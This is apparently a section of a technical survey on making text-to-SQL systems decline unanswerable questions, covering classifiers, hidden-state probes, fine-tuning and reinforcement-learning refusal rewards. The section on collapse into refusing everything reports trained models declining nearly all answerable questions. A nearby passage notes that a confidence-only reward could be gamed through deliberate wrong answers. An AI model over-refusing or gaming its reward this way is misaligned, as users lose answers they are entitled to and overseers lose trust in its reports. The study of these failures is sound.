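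The classifier can be as simple as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Tutubalina, Somov and Dontsov (2024) used this method with hand-designed features in *AIRI NLP Team at EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task*. It is quick to train and easy to inspect, though on EHRSQL any trained classifier can exploit the wording shortcuts described above.

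A classifier that judges the question first works with any parser, including a commercial one the team cannot retrain. The parser also does not have to write queries for the questions the classifier rejects.

### Two labels or several

A classifier needs only two labels to decide whether the parser should run, but more labels let the system choose what to do next. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the system identifies what is missing if a question lacks information. If a question is ambiguous, it points out the unclear words and asks the user about them. *PRACTIQ* has four categories of ambiguous question and four of unanswerable question. Its baseline system first predicts the category, then writes a clarification or, for some ambiguous questions, SQL that covers several readings.

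Each extra label needs its own examples, and even annotators find some of the boundaries unclear. However, confusing two unanswerable labels does less harm than confusing either with "answerable", because the system still declines and only its explanation is wrong. A team can therefore train the classifier with several labels and have the system decline when the total probability of the unanswerable ones exceeds a single threshold. The system then uses the individual labels only to word its reply.

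### The loss function and the threshold

For two labels, let y be 1 if the question is answerable and 0 if it is not, and let p̂ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is answerable. Training minimizes the average of the binary cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × log p̂ + (1 − y) × log(1 − p̂)]

If the question is answerable and p̂ is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If p̂ is 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The classifier computes p̂ by applying the sigmoid function to a raw score. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is p̂ − y, so each training step moves the score in proportion to the error. With several labels, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one.

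The gate declines a question if p̂ is below a threshold τ, which the team sets using held-out questions. One method is to choose an acceptable rate of false refusals, such as 5%, and set τ so that 5% of the answerable held-out questions fall below it. The team can then measure what share of the unanswerable held-out questions the gate would stop.

The reliability score gives another way to set τ. Under RS(c), the system should decline any question whose probability of being unanswerable exceeds 1/(2 + c), which is the same as requiring

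p̂ ≥ (1 + c)/(2 + c)

The threshold is 0.83 for c = 4 and 0.92 for c = 10, assuming the parser never fails on answerable questions. If the parser gets 93% of those right and nothing checks its queries afterwards, the thresholds rise to about 0.88 and 0.98.

The estimates must also reflect the share of users' questions that are unanswerable. Suppose half the training questions are unanswerable but only 10% of users' questions are. A question with p̂ = 0.5 has even odds of being answerable in the training data, but nine-to-one odds in real use, which is a probability of 0.9. This assumes that questions of each kind are otherwise similar in training and real use. Without correction for the different shares, the gate would decline far too often.

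### An early baseline

Zhang and colleagues built the first classifier for TriageSQL from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The input was the question followed by the column names, with a special token between them, and the output was one of the five labels. They trained it on up to 10,000 examples of each type and tested it on 500 of each.

| Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
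|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated input | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Missing information | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ambiguous | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Beyond SQL | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Answerable | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The classifier recognized fewer than half of the questions with missing information and hardly any of the ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ambiguous questions may be inherently difficult. The training set also had only 956 of them, which probably contributed. The classifier scored high on questions beyond SQL, probably partly because many examples of that type were statements rather than questions.

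The precision of 0.39 for "answerable" is the most important figure for a parser placed behind this classifier. A recall of 0.82 means 410 of the 500 answerable questions pass. If these 410 are 39% of everything that passes, about 1,050 questions reach the parser, and roughly 640 of them have no correct query. Even a perfect parser would return a wrong answer to about six in ten of the questions it received.

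Four fifths of the test questions were unanswerable, though, a far higher share than most systems would face. The gate let through about 32% of the unanswerable questions and stopped 18% of the answerable ones. If ten of every 100 questions were unanswerable, with the same mix of types, the gate would stop about seven unanswerable questions and 16 answerable ones. About 96% of the questions reaching the parser would then be answerable, up from 90% without a gate. Even with a perfect parser, the gate would improve the reliability score only if the penalty c is above about 1.4.

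The mix of question types in the test set also makes the gate look better than it is. Half of the unanswerable questions are unrelated input or tasks beyond SQL, which are easy to recognize. The gate accepted more than half of the questions in the other two types as answerable, and real users may ask mostly those types.

### What users of one product asked

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Know What I don’t Know*, examined about 3,000 questions that had failed in a commercial text-to-SQL product, covering more than 30 tables from fields such as education, finance and government. Nearly 20% of the questions were ambiguous or unanswerable.

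| Problem | Example | Share of these questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous column | "top rating movie", with three rating columns | 45% |
| Ambiguous value | "Jack", who appears as an engineer and as a constructor | 10% |
| Missing column | "model name", in a table that lists only brands | 30% |
| Missing value | "Private hospitals", a category not in the table | 7% |
| Missing formula | "balance of trade", with columns for exports and imports | 6% |
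| Beyond SQL | a bar chart | 2% |

Ambiguous and missing columns account for three quarters of the problems, and tasks beyond SQL for only 2%. These shares may differ among all users' questions, because the questions studied had all already failed. The missing formula is a weakness of the parsers of the time. The question is answerable because a balance of trade is by definition exports minus imports, and a current language model would supply that formula.

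### Marking the words that cause the problem

A label for the whole question doesn't show the user which part to change. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model to label each word in a question, such as "What is the score where record is 0–2?" Each word is labeled as referring to a column, referring to a value, ambiguous, missing from the table, or none of these. The system treats a question as ambiguous if any word is labeled ambiguous, and as unanswerable if any word is labeled missing from the table.

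| Columns in the table | Label for "score" |
|---|---|
| Date, Attendance, Record, Score | column |
| Date, Attendance, Record | missing |
| Date, Attendance, Record, Our Score, Opponent Score | ambiguous |

In all three cases, "record" refers to a column and "0–2" to a value.

The training data came from two collections of answerable questions, WikiSQL and WTQ. A program made questions unanswerable by deleting a column that the reference query used, and ambiguous by replacing that column with two related ones, as in the last row of the table. This produced about 23,000 examples. Three annotators checked the replacement columns for the development and test sets and rejected 5% as poor.

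Labelling every word by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers derived the labels from the reference queries. A query shows which columns and values the question needs, but not which words express them. One component of the model learned to match words with columns and values, and its matches served as training labels for the component that marks the words. When the researchers deleted a column, they labelled the words that had matched it "missing".

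On the generated test set, the model correctly labelled 83.2% of ambiguous words and 80.3% of missing ones. An earlier matching model, adapted for the comparison, reached 76.4% and 71.4%, and simple string matching reached 57.8% and 60.7%. On the 3,000 real questions, which the researchers had kept out of training, the new model's accuracy fell to 75.2% and 70.2%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model learned to detect altered tables, which only the problematic training examples had. The data lacked a control like the one in TriageSQL, where some answerable questions also lost columns.

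These percentages don't directly measure how well the model would screen questions. Of the errors the researchers examined, 55% involved marking too many or too few words, which would often leave the decision about the whole question unchanged. But a longer question gives the model more chances to flag a word wrongly. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for each label, but not the share of answerable questions the system would refuse, which a team would need to know before using it.

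The main benefit is that users learn which words in their question caused the problem. In the researchers' user study, people could correct 90% of the problematic questions once they saw this explanation. When the problem was a missing column, they must have asked for something else, since an explanation doesn't add data to the table.

### Reading the decision from inside a language model

Wang and colleagues built on BERT, a small language model. A large language model that writes SQL processes the question and schema before it produces its first word, and its internal state may contain evidence of a mismatch between them that does not appear in its output. *LatentRefusal* trains a gate to use this evidence.

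1. The software puts the schema and the question into a prompt and feeds it to a language model with about eight billion parameters, either Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. The model is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its weights.
2. The model processes the prompt once. It consists of a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a new list of 4,096 numbers.
3. The software takes these lists from one layer near the middle and passes them to a probe, a separate network with 19 million parameters.
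4. The probe combines information across tokens, averages the result and outputs p̂, the probability that the question is answerable.
5. If p̂ is below the threshold, the system declines. Otherwise the parser starts to write SQL.

The probe's design addresses an imbalance in the prompt. Most of the tokens describe the schema, while the evidence of a problem may lie in one or two words of the question. Each of the probe's four layers therefore adds a gated step to the usual operations. For an input x, this step computes

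W_d × (SiLU(W_g × x) ⊙ (W_u × x))

where the three W's are learned tables of weights, SiLU is a smooth function that returns values near zero for strongly negative inputs, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The first factor can thus shrink parts of the second almost to nothing, which lets the probe suppress irrelevant schema text. On TriageSQL, the full probe reached an F1 of 87.1, compared with 85.4 without the gated step and 70.4 for a simple linear probe. The choice of layer mattered much less. Even the model's last layer gave 86.5.

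Training needs only about 300 labelled questions and takes ten minutes on one data-centre GPU. Label smoothing, which uses targets slightly below 1 and above 0 in the loss, gave the best results. It discourages extreme estimates and raised F1 from 84.8 to 87.1.

The probe's average F1 over four datasets was 88.5 with Llama and 88.8 with Qwen. The next table compares it with other methods, all using Qwen except the last.

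| Method | TriageSQL | AMBROSIA | Private finance data | SQuAD 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 66.6 | 58.0 | 72.7 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| Self-evaluation | 56.3 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 87.4 | 68.0 |
| SAPLMA | 82.6 | 81.2 | 97.8 | 76.8 | 84.6 |
| LatentRefusal | 87.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Prompted DeepSeek-Chat | 77.8 | 70.3 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 83.2 |

Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled outputs disagree. Self-evaluation has the model judge whether its own output is correct. SAPLMA is an older probe that reads only the last token. AMBROSIA consists of clear and ambiguous questions about databases, while SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and involves no SQL.

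The lead over SAPLMA comes largely from SQuAD. Without it, the average with Qwen is 88.9, against 87.2 for SAPLMA, a gap that could be due to chance with 300 test questions per dataset. With Llama, the lead on the same three datasets is 3.8 points. The comparison with prompting is also limited, because DeepSeek-Chat was the only prompted model and PremiseSQL showed that models respond very differently to the same prompt.

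The probe adds about 2 ms to a 52 ms pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy needs ten passes. The parser has to make that pass anyway if it uses the same model and prompt, but if the parser is a different model, the whole pass is added time. In a production system on a cheaper GPU, the decision took about 467 ms in total.

### What an F1 of 87 leaves open

F1 combines two kinds of error that a team needs to know separately. For the TriageSQL result, *LatentRefusal* also reports an accuracy of 85.0%, a precision of 77.2% and a recall of 99.8%. These figures imply that about half of the test questions were in the class counted as positive, and that the probe misclassified about 30% of the other half.

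The paper doesn't make clear which half that was. The difference matters because a hospital might accept a gate that stops 30% of answerable questions but reject one that lets through 30% of unanswerable ones. The training labels use 1 for answerable questions, which would mean that the gate let through 30% of the unanswerable ones. But the discussion treats the high recall as success in detecting refusals, which would mean that the gate stopped 30% of the answerable ones.

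When half of the questions are positive, a program that labels every question positive has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. Semantic entropy's F1 of 66.6% on TriageSQL is no better than this baseline.

The scores on the private finance data are suspiciously high. With Qwen, every probe trained on labelled questions scored above 97, and so did the prompted model. In two published examples from a finance deployment, a detailed request for quarterly reports with a certain status and profit received a p̂ of 0.996, while a vague request about the transparency of a bank's financial statements received 0.000. These requests differ so much in style that a classifier might separate them without using the schema. The comparison included no method restricted to the question's words, so the size of this effect is unknown.

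*LatentRefusal* reports that the probe has more trouble with close substitutes, such as revenue for gross profit, and with questions that require joining several tables. The hall capacity question involves a close substitute. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. It counts ambiguous questions as unanswerable, so a refusal doesn't indicate whether the software should ask the user for clarification.

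### Databases that were not in the training data

In the main comparison, the researchers trained and tested a separate probe on each dataset. They describe SQuAD as a test of generalization to another task, but they trained the SQuAD probe on SQuAD itself. *LatentRefusal* reports no result for a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another, and the researchers say the probe currently needs retraining for each new deployment. Retraining on 300 examples takes little compute, but someone still has to collect and label them.

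Mortensen, Andersen and Hansen, in *Schema Guided Abstention Mechanism for NL2SQL*, a student project at Aalborg University with the drug company Novo Nordisk, aimed for a gate that needs no labels from the target database. They trained it on Spider and an altered version of BIRD, then tested it on databases it had not encountered, including hospital records from EHRSQL and descriptions of clinical trials. It outperformed earlier abstention systems in recall and in F2, a relative of F1:

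F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F2 gives recall more weight than precision. A gate with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.78, although half of the questions it refuses are answerable. The result is therefore good evidence that a gate can detect unanswerable questions on a new database, but weaker evidence that it lets answerable ones through. When the researchers connected the gate to a parser, both accuracy and reliability improved.

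For large databases, their system first selected the tables and columns relevant to the question and gave the gate only those. The full system worked better without this step, probably because the selection sometimes drops a column the question needs, and the gate then correctly detects that the column is missing from its input.

### Information a gate does not have

A classifier that receives only the question and the schema will accept "Which shows did the Lakeside Orchestra play?" even if the orchestra isn't in the database, because detecting a missing value requires checking the data. Wang and colleagues included the table's cells in the model's input, which is feasible for small web tables but not for millions of rows. Mortensen and colleagues added a few sample values for each column. These samples show how a column stores its data, but they can't prove that a value is absent.

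A column's name can also be broader than its contents. In an example from the Aalborg project, a user asks for the one-year mortality rate after heart transplants. The database has a column called mortality_status, but it records only deaths during surgery. A gate needs a written description of the column to detect that the question can't be answered.

Retrieval can supply some of this information. Before the classifier runs, software searches the stored values, column descriptions or past questions and adds the closest matches to the input. This approach is called retrieval-augmented generation, and *RAG-based Unanswerable Question Detection in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2025) applies it to medical databases. The software for the cancer database did something similar when it chose stored examples resembling each new question for its prompts. Searching the values directly is the most promising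 option for names and categories, because the search covers the whole column.

A gate cannot determine from the question alone whether the parser will succeed. Lee, Chay and Choi (2025) make this objection to filters that run before the parser in *SCARE*. In one of their examples, the question is "How many people were admitted to the hospital?" It is answerable, so any gate should pass it, but the parser's query counted a patient admitted three times as three people. In the first section's example of 100 questions, a perfect gate would stop the ten unanswerable questions but would not prevent any of the six wrong answers to answerable ones.

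## Training the parser itself to decline

A gate and a parser both have to compare the question with the schema. One model can do both jobs if its training includes questions for which the correct output is a refusal. Developers can supply such questions in supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both.

### Fine-tuning with a "no query" target

The simplest method adds unanswerable questions to the fine-tuning data, each paired with a fixed word, such as "null", instead of SQL. Because this target is so short, nearly all of what the model learns from these examples is which first token to choose, "SELECT" or "null". The probability it gives to "null" then works much like a gate's estimate that the question is unanswerable.

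As with a gate, that probability reflects the share of refusals in the training data, but adjusting that share is an unreliable way to control it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. When 10%, 20% and 30% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, the agent declined 11%, 13% and 11% of the test questions. When they trained it from scratch with reinforcement learning, using the same shares of unanswerable questions, it declined 6%, 29% and 52%. When they fine-tuned it before reinforcement learning, it declined less than 2% at every share. A team therefore has to measure the refusal rate after training.

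The model may also learn to recognize the types of unanswerable question it saw in training without learning to check the schema. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, trained a small parser for the carmaker Li Auto. Some of their unanswerable questions asked for a measure the company had never defined, such as "High-Intent Leads". Others were ordinary questions whose column the researchers had deleted from the schema. After fine-tuning, the parser correctly declined 86% of the first kind and 42% of the second. It probably did worse on the second kind because it had to check the schema to notice that a column was missing, whereas an undefined measure stands out in the question's wording.

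### Self-training on unlabelled questions

Labelling the questions a parser should refuse takes a lot of work, but a system in use collects unlabelled questions without extra effort. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2024) used such questions in their winning entry to the shared task on hospital records, described in *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*.

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on the 5,124 training questions, of which 450 were unanswerable. The prompt contained the schema and an instruction to output "null" if no query was possible.
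2. The fine-tuned model processed the development and test questions, which came without labels.
3. The researchers took questions that received "null" and added them to the training set with "null" as the target. These targets are pseudo-labels, since no person checked them.
4. They fine-tuned the model again on the enlarged set.
5. Two filters removed doubtful queries. One declined the queries with the highest entropy, measured on the least certain token. The other ran the remaining queries and declined any that failed or returned nothing.

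Two of these steps used the same questions that the system would be scored on. The pseudo-labels came from the development and test questions, which differed considerably from the training questions. The researchers also set the entropy cutoff from the share of unanswerable questions in the set they were about to predict. A live system won't have future questions or their labels in advance. It could train on past questions and estimate the share from a labelled sample, but the gain might be smaller.

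The size of that gain is unknown even for the competition, because Jo and colleagues published no comparison with and without self-training. Their scores suggest that the filters mattered more. RS(0) and RS(10) differ by ten times the share of wrong outputs. The scores therefore imply about 175 wrong outputs on the 1,163 development questions without filters, 10 with the execution filter and 2 with both filters.

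The execution filter also raised RS(0) by 13 points. RS(0) doesn't penalize errors, so a filter can raise it only by declining unanswerable questions. The model must therefore have written queries for at least 153 of them. If 20% of the development questions were unanswerable, as in the test set, that is about two thirds of the unanswerable ones.

Pseudo-labels are also limited because they add only questions that the model already declines, so they don't teach it to decline the types of unanswerable questions it misses. If the model wrongly declines an answerable question, that refusal becomes a training target.

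### Choosing among candidate queries and "none"

A parser that writes a query token by token never compares it with complete alternatives. Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam (2024) built *RetinaQA*, a parser for knowledge bases that first lists candidate queries and then scores them, so it can reject them all.

It lists candidates in two ways. First, it finds the entities named in the question, follows stored facts up to two steps from each, turns these paths into queries and keeps the best ten. Second, a language model writes sketches, which are queries with blanks for the entities, types and relations. A program fills the blanks with the entities from the question and the ten most relevant types and relations, and keeps every valid combination.

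A model then scores each candidate query, taking the question and the query together as input. Training raises the correct query's score relative to the others. If the highest score is below a threshold, the parser returns "no knowledge". Otherwise it runs the highest-scoring query and returns "no answer" if the result is empty.

Suppose a user asks where C. Manning works. If the fact linking Manning to Stanford is missing, no stored path leads to the answer. The second method can still build the "works at" query, but the query returns nothing. If the whole "works at" relation is missing, neither method can build the right query, and the remaining candidates should all score low.

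Faldu and colleagues compared their parser with three others on GrailQAbility, the dataset made by deleting parts of Freebase. The table shows the percentage of questions with exactly the right output, which for an unanswerable question is either "no knowledge" or the correct query with an empty result. "Before" means training only on answerable questions, without a threshold, and "After" means training on both answerable and unanswerable questions, with a threshold.

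| Parser | Answerable, before | Answerable, after | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 74.2 | 68.1 | 5.7 | 67.2 |
| TIARA | 75.6 | 67.0 | 9.2 | 66.7 |
| Pangu | 74.0 | 71.6 | 15.1 | 55.0 |
| RetinaQA | 77.4 | 75.2 | 38.5 | 82.1 |

Learning to decline lowered scores on answerable questions by six points for RnG-KBQA and nine for TIARA, which both write their queries token by token. The drop was only about two points for Pangu and RetinaQA, which score candidates. RetinaQA also needed few examples of refusal. The threshold alone raised its score on unanswerable questions to 71.2, compared with 40.1 from unanswerable training questions alone. TIARA scored 24.2 with the threshold alone and 62.2 with the training questions alone.

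Pangu almost never gave the right output when a fact was missing, because it builds its queries along stored paths. RetinaQA gave the right output in 76% of these cases. Its overall result on unanswerable questions fell from 89.9% for familiar kinds of gap to 75.2% for new ones, so it too partly relies on what it saw in training.

The method is harder to apply to SQL, where nested queries and calculations allow far more combinations than a program can list. A text-to-SQL system could instead sample several queries from a parser and score those. RetinaQA also doesn't show the user what is missing.

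### Why execution rewards never favour a refusal

Reinforcement learning for text-to-SQL usually gives a reward of 1 when a query returns the expected result and 0 otherwise, so a refusal gets the same reward as a wrong query. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewarding outcomes without rewarding abstention makes a model less likely to decline.

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, proved that such training does not systematically discourage an error if queries with the error earn the same average reward as queries without it. In their simulation, 20% of queries had unnecessary joins that left the result unchanged, both before and after 2,000 training steps, while errors that usually changed the result fell from 30% to 0.4%.

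The same reasoning applies to unanswerable questions. An invented query and a refusal both earn 0, so the model learns nothing from the difference.

Some rewards discourage refusal even more. *TRUST-SQL* (2026), which is unrelated to the TrustSQL benchmark, gives 0.2 to a query that runs but returns the wrong result and 0 to one that fails to run. *MARS-SQL* (2025) and *SERL-SQL* (2026) give 1 for a correct query, 0 for a valid but wrong one and −1 for invalid output. If the software treats a refusal as invalid, the model earns more by guessing.

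### Rewarding a justified refusal

*Abstain-R1* describes a reward that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang tested it on mathematics and general questions, not on text-to-SQL.

| Output | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| Refusal without it | −1 | 0.3 |

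A small language model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. The reward implies a rule for when to decline. Let e be the probability that the question is unanswerable, a the chance of a right answer if it is answerable, and k the chance of a right explanation if it is not. The expected rewards are

answering: (1 − e) × a

declining: e × (0.3 + 0.7k) − (1 − e)

Declining is better if

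e > (1 + a) / (1.3 + a + 0.7k)

With a = 0.5 and k = 0.8, the model should decline only if e is above 0.64. Even in the case most favourable to refusal, where a = 0 and k = 1, e must exceed 0.5. For a perfect parser that always explains correctly, the threshold is 0.67, compared with 1/12 under RS(10). A company that fears wrong answers would therefore need a different reward. The model also never learns from this reward to decline an answerable question that it would probably get wrong, because it loses a point for refusing but none for a wrong answer.

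The researchers first fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on 4,600 examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. They also varied the penalty for refusing an answerable question.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
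| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Penalty 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Penalty 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Without the penalty, the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. The formula predicts a shift in this direction. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.8, removing the penalty lowers the threshold for e from 0.64 to 0.37. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which deals with questions about time, also gives a false refusal a reward of 0, but it gives a right answer up to 2, which adds another incentive to answer.

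*Abstain-R1* reports that training improved refusals while preserving the original model's performance on answerable questions. But a version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more, so learning to decline considerably reduced accuracy on those questions.

### A refusal reward that adjusts

A reward can also teach a model to decline questions that are too hard for it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives every abstention the same reward and adjusts the size of that reward to control how often the model abstains. But when Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained their search agent from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing, it declined 99.9% of the questions.

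Such a small reward can have this effect because the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, rescales each reward relative to the others in its group of attempts. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are wrong and earn 0, and the other is a refusal. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the refusal gets a training signal of √15, or about 3.9, whether its reward was 0.05 or 1. An agent that has not yet learned to search produces many such groups.

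The researchers' remedy sets a separate refusal reward for each question. They first estimate p, the share of attempts that an ordinary version of the agent gets right, and raise it to 0.05 if it is lower. The base reward for refusing is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For p = 0.3 and γ = 1, refusing earns 0.7, far more than the 0.3 the agent can expect from answering. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.21 and answering is better. The break-even point moves from p = 0.5 to about 0.25.

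During training, the software also compares the agent's refusal rate with the rate these estimates imply. The reward for refusing falls, to as low as −1, if the agent refuses too often, and rises if it refuses too rarely.

The next table shows the results after an initial round of fine-tuning, per 100 questions.

| Refusal reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 1 | 44 |
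| Fixed at 0.2 | 49 | 24 | 27 |
| Adjustable, γ = 0.2 | 53 | 19 | 28 |

The adjustable reward prevented about as many wrong answers as the fixed one and kept four more correct ones. It also worked without prior fine-tuning; the agent then declined 25% of the questions and got 46% right. But the experiments used one model with seven billion parameters and questions about Wikipedia. A parser would need another rule for unanswerable questions, because p would be 0 for them and, with γ = 0.2, the floor of 0.05 would cap their base reward at 0.45.

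### A text-to-SQL result

Tian and colleagues trained a text-to-SQL model with a reward for declining. They generated about 20,000 training examples from Li Auto's business data and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model, before applying reinforcement learning. Half of their benchmark calls for SQL, and the other half for a refusal or a question to the user.

Their reward adds 1.0 for a reply in the required format, 0.9 for valid SQL, and 1.5 for a correct result. If the right reply is text, any text earns the 0.9, and the 1.5 depends on how closely it resembles a reference reply. Refusing an answerable question therefore earns about 1.0, compared with 3.4 for a correct query. On an unanswerable question, a refusal that matches the reference earns about 3.4, but by the published formula an invented but valid query still earns 1.9. A model that is sure its SQL is correct if the question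 is answerable should thus decline when e exceeds 2.4/3.9, or about 0.62, which is close to the threshold in *Abstain-R1*.

| Task | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQL questions | 62.3% | 90.8% |
| Multi-step SQL questions | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Refusal: deleted column | 42.4% | 93.3% |
| Refusal: undefined measure | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| Clarifying an ambiguous question | 68.8% | 94.5% |
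| Asking for a required detail | 55.8% | 92.4% |

The gain on deleted columns matters most, because the question's wording gives the parser the least help there. If the parser got 90.8% of the ordinary SQL questions right, it wrongly declined at most 9.2% of them.

However, the test questions come from the same generated collection as the training questions and concern the same company, so these results don't show how the parser would handle questions from real users or about another schema. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal reward, because the researchers removed other parts of the reward one at a time but kept this one in every version.

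### Collapse into refusing everything

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to decline everything when training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. This reward is meant to reduce wrong answers, and a model that followed Chow's rule under it would decline exactly the questions it was too likely to get wrong.

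The collapse starts when answering every question would lose points on average. In one of their simulations, half of the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer, the other half have a 20% chance, and c is 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The model should answer only the easy ones, but early in training it barely distinguishes the two, so the quickest way to raise its average score is to answer fewer questions of both kinds.

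Developers usually add a term to the training objective, the KL penalty, that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. It fails here for a mathematical reason. Let s be the probability that the model answers, v the raw score behind it, v₀ the original value of v, and m the expected score for answering. The training push on v is

s × (1 − s) × [m − β × (v − v₀)]

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first two factors multiply both the reward and the pull back. Together they are 0.25 when s is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when s is 0.001. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets hardly any push to start again from either source.

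This collapse can look like progress on the usual training curve, because average reward starts well below zero and climbs towards zero as the model learns to decline every question. In the simulation with the clearest confidence signal, the best possible policy answers 47% of the questions and scores 0.20, while a policy that always declines scores 0. A reward that levels off at zero is therefore a warning sign. So is falling coverage on answerable questions, which a team should plot alongside the reward.

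Che and colleagues also tested real models on trivia questions. They set aside 500 questions that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a paired control run, they changed only one thing, removing the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three repetitions.

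A model with seven billion parameters began declining nearly every question just as quickly and started to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps, so a shorter run would have ended before it recovered.

These experiments used short factual questions, one family of models and a refusal given as a single first token. A parser trained to output "null" decides in much the same way, but one that reasons first or refuses in free text may behave differently. The first condition for collapse is easy to meet in text-to-SQL. For example, if 20% of the training questions are unanswerable and the parser gets 90% of the others right, answering everything scores 0.72 − 10 × 0.28 = −2.08 at c = 10.

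### Preventing the collapse

A stronger KL penalty is not a reliable fix, because its effect weakens along with the reward. Discarding groups in which every attempt is a refusal doesn't help either, since Che and colleagues proved that this leaves the expected update per attempt unchanged.

Their own remedy takes refusal out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence r between 0 and 1. Its reward is

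α × Y + 1 − (Y − r)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards calibrated confidence, and the system declines only in use, when r is below the bar from Chow's rule. The weight α must exceed 1. With the confidence part alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and says so scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by always giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With α = 2, honest effort earns 1.39 and deliberate failure still earns 1.

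Trained this way, the smaller model answered about 80% of the questions in the set it could mostly handle, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. For a parser, developers could count every query for an unanswerable question as wrong, so that the model learns to report low confidence on those questions. They could also change the penalty c later without retraining. But the parser would still write a query for every question, and the user can't tell from a low confidence score what is missing.

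If refusal must stay in training, for instance because the parser should learn to explain it, the other experiments suggest some precautions. Fine-tuning on both answerable and unanswerable questions should come before reinforcement learning. The reward should penalize false refusals, and the refusal reward should fall when refusals become too frequent. A team can also begin with a small c and enough easy questions that answering everything earns a positive score.

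The paired test works with any of these methods. Before training, the team sets aside answerable questions that the parser gets right. At regular intervals during training, the team records how many of these questions the parser declines and how many it gets right when it is not allowed to decline. If the parser declines more often while its forced answers stay correct, the team should stop the run and change the reward.

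## Withholding a query after it has been written

Even with a perfect answerability gate, the parser can get some answerable questions wrong, as when it omits the WHERE line and the query returns a total of 6632 people for the Northern Symphony. A second check, run after the parser has written its query, can withhold that answer and also stop unanswerable questions that the gate missed. Unlike the gate, this check can use the query, its result and often the probabilities the model assigned to each token.

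### Measuring doubt in the tokens

At each position l in the query, the model gives every possible token v a probability p_l(v). Lee and colleagues tested two ways of turning these probabilities into one score:

highest token entropy = max over l of [−Σ p_l(v) × log p_l(v)]

lowest token probability = min over l of [max over v of p_l(v)]

Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over several tokens. Both scores are based on the query's most uncertain token.

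Suppose the Northern Symphony query has 20 tokens. When choosing the function, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to SUM, 0.3 to COUNT and 0.1 to AVG. At each of the other 19 tokens, it assigns 0.98 to the chosen token and 0.02 to one alternative. Using natural logarithms, the highest token entropy is 0.90, at the function, and the entropy at every other token is 0.10. The lowest token probability is 0.6.

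Averages and products are less suitable here. The average probability of the chosen tokens is 0.96, which hides the model's doubt about SUM. Their product is 0.41, but it would be only 0.67 even if the model were as sure of SUM as of the other 19 tokens, so the product penalizes long queries.

Some token choices in a SQL query don't affect its result. When estimating a model's confidence from token probabilities, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, ignored optional words such as AS and combined the probabilities of equivalent spellings such as `!=` and `<>`. With four language models on Spider and BIRD, this method did better than asking the model how confident it was or comparing several sampled queries.

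### A probability threshold in practice

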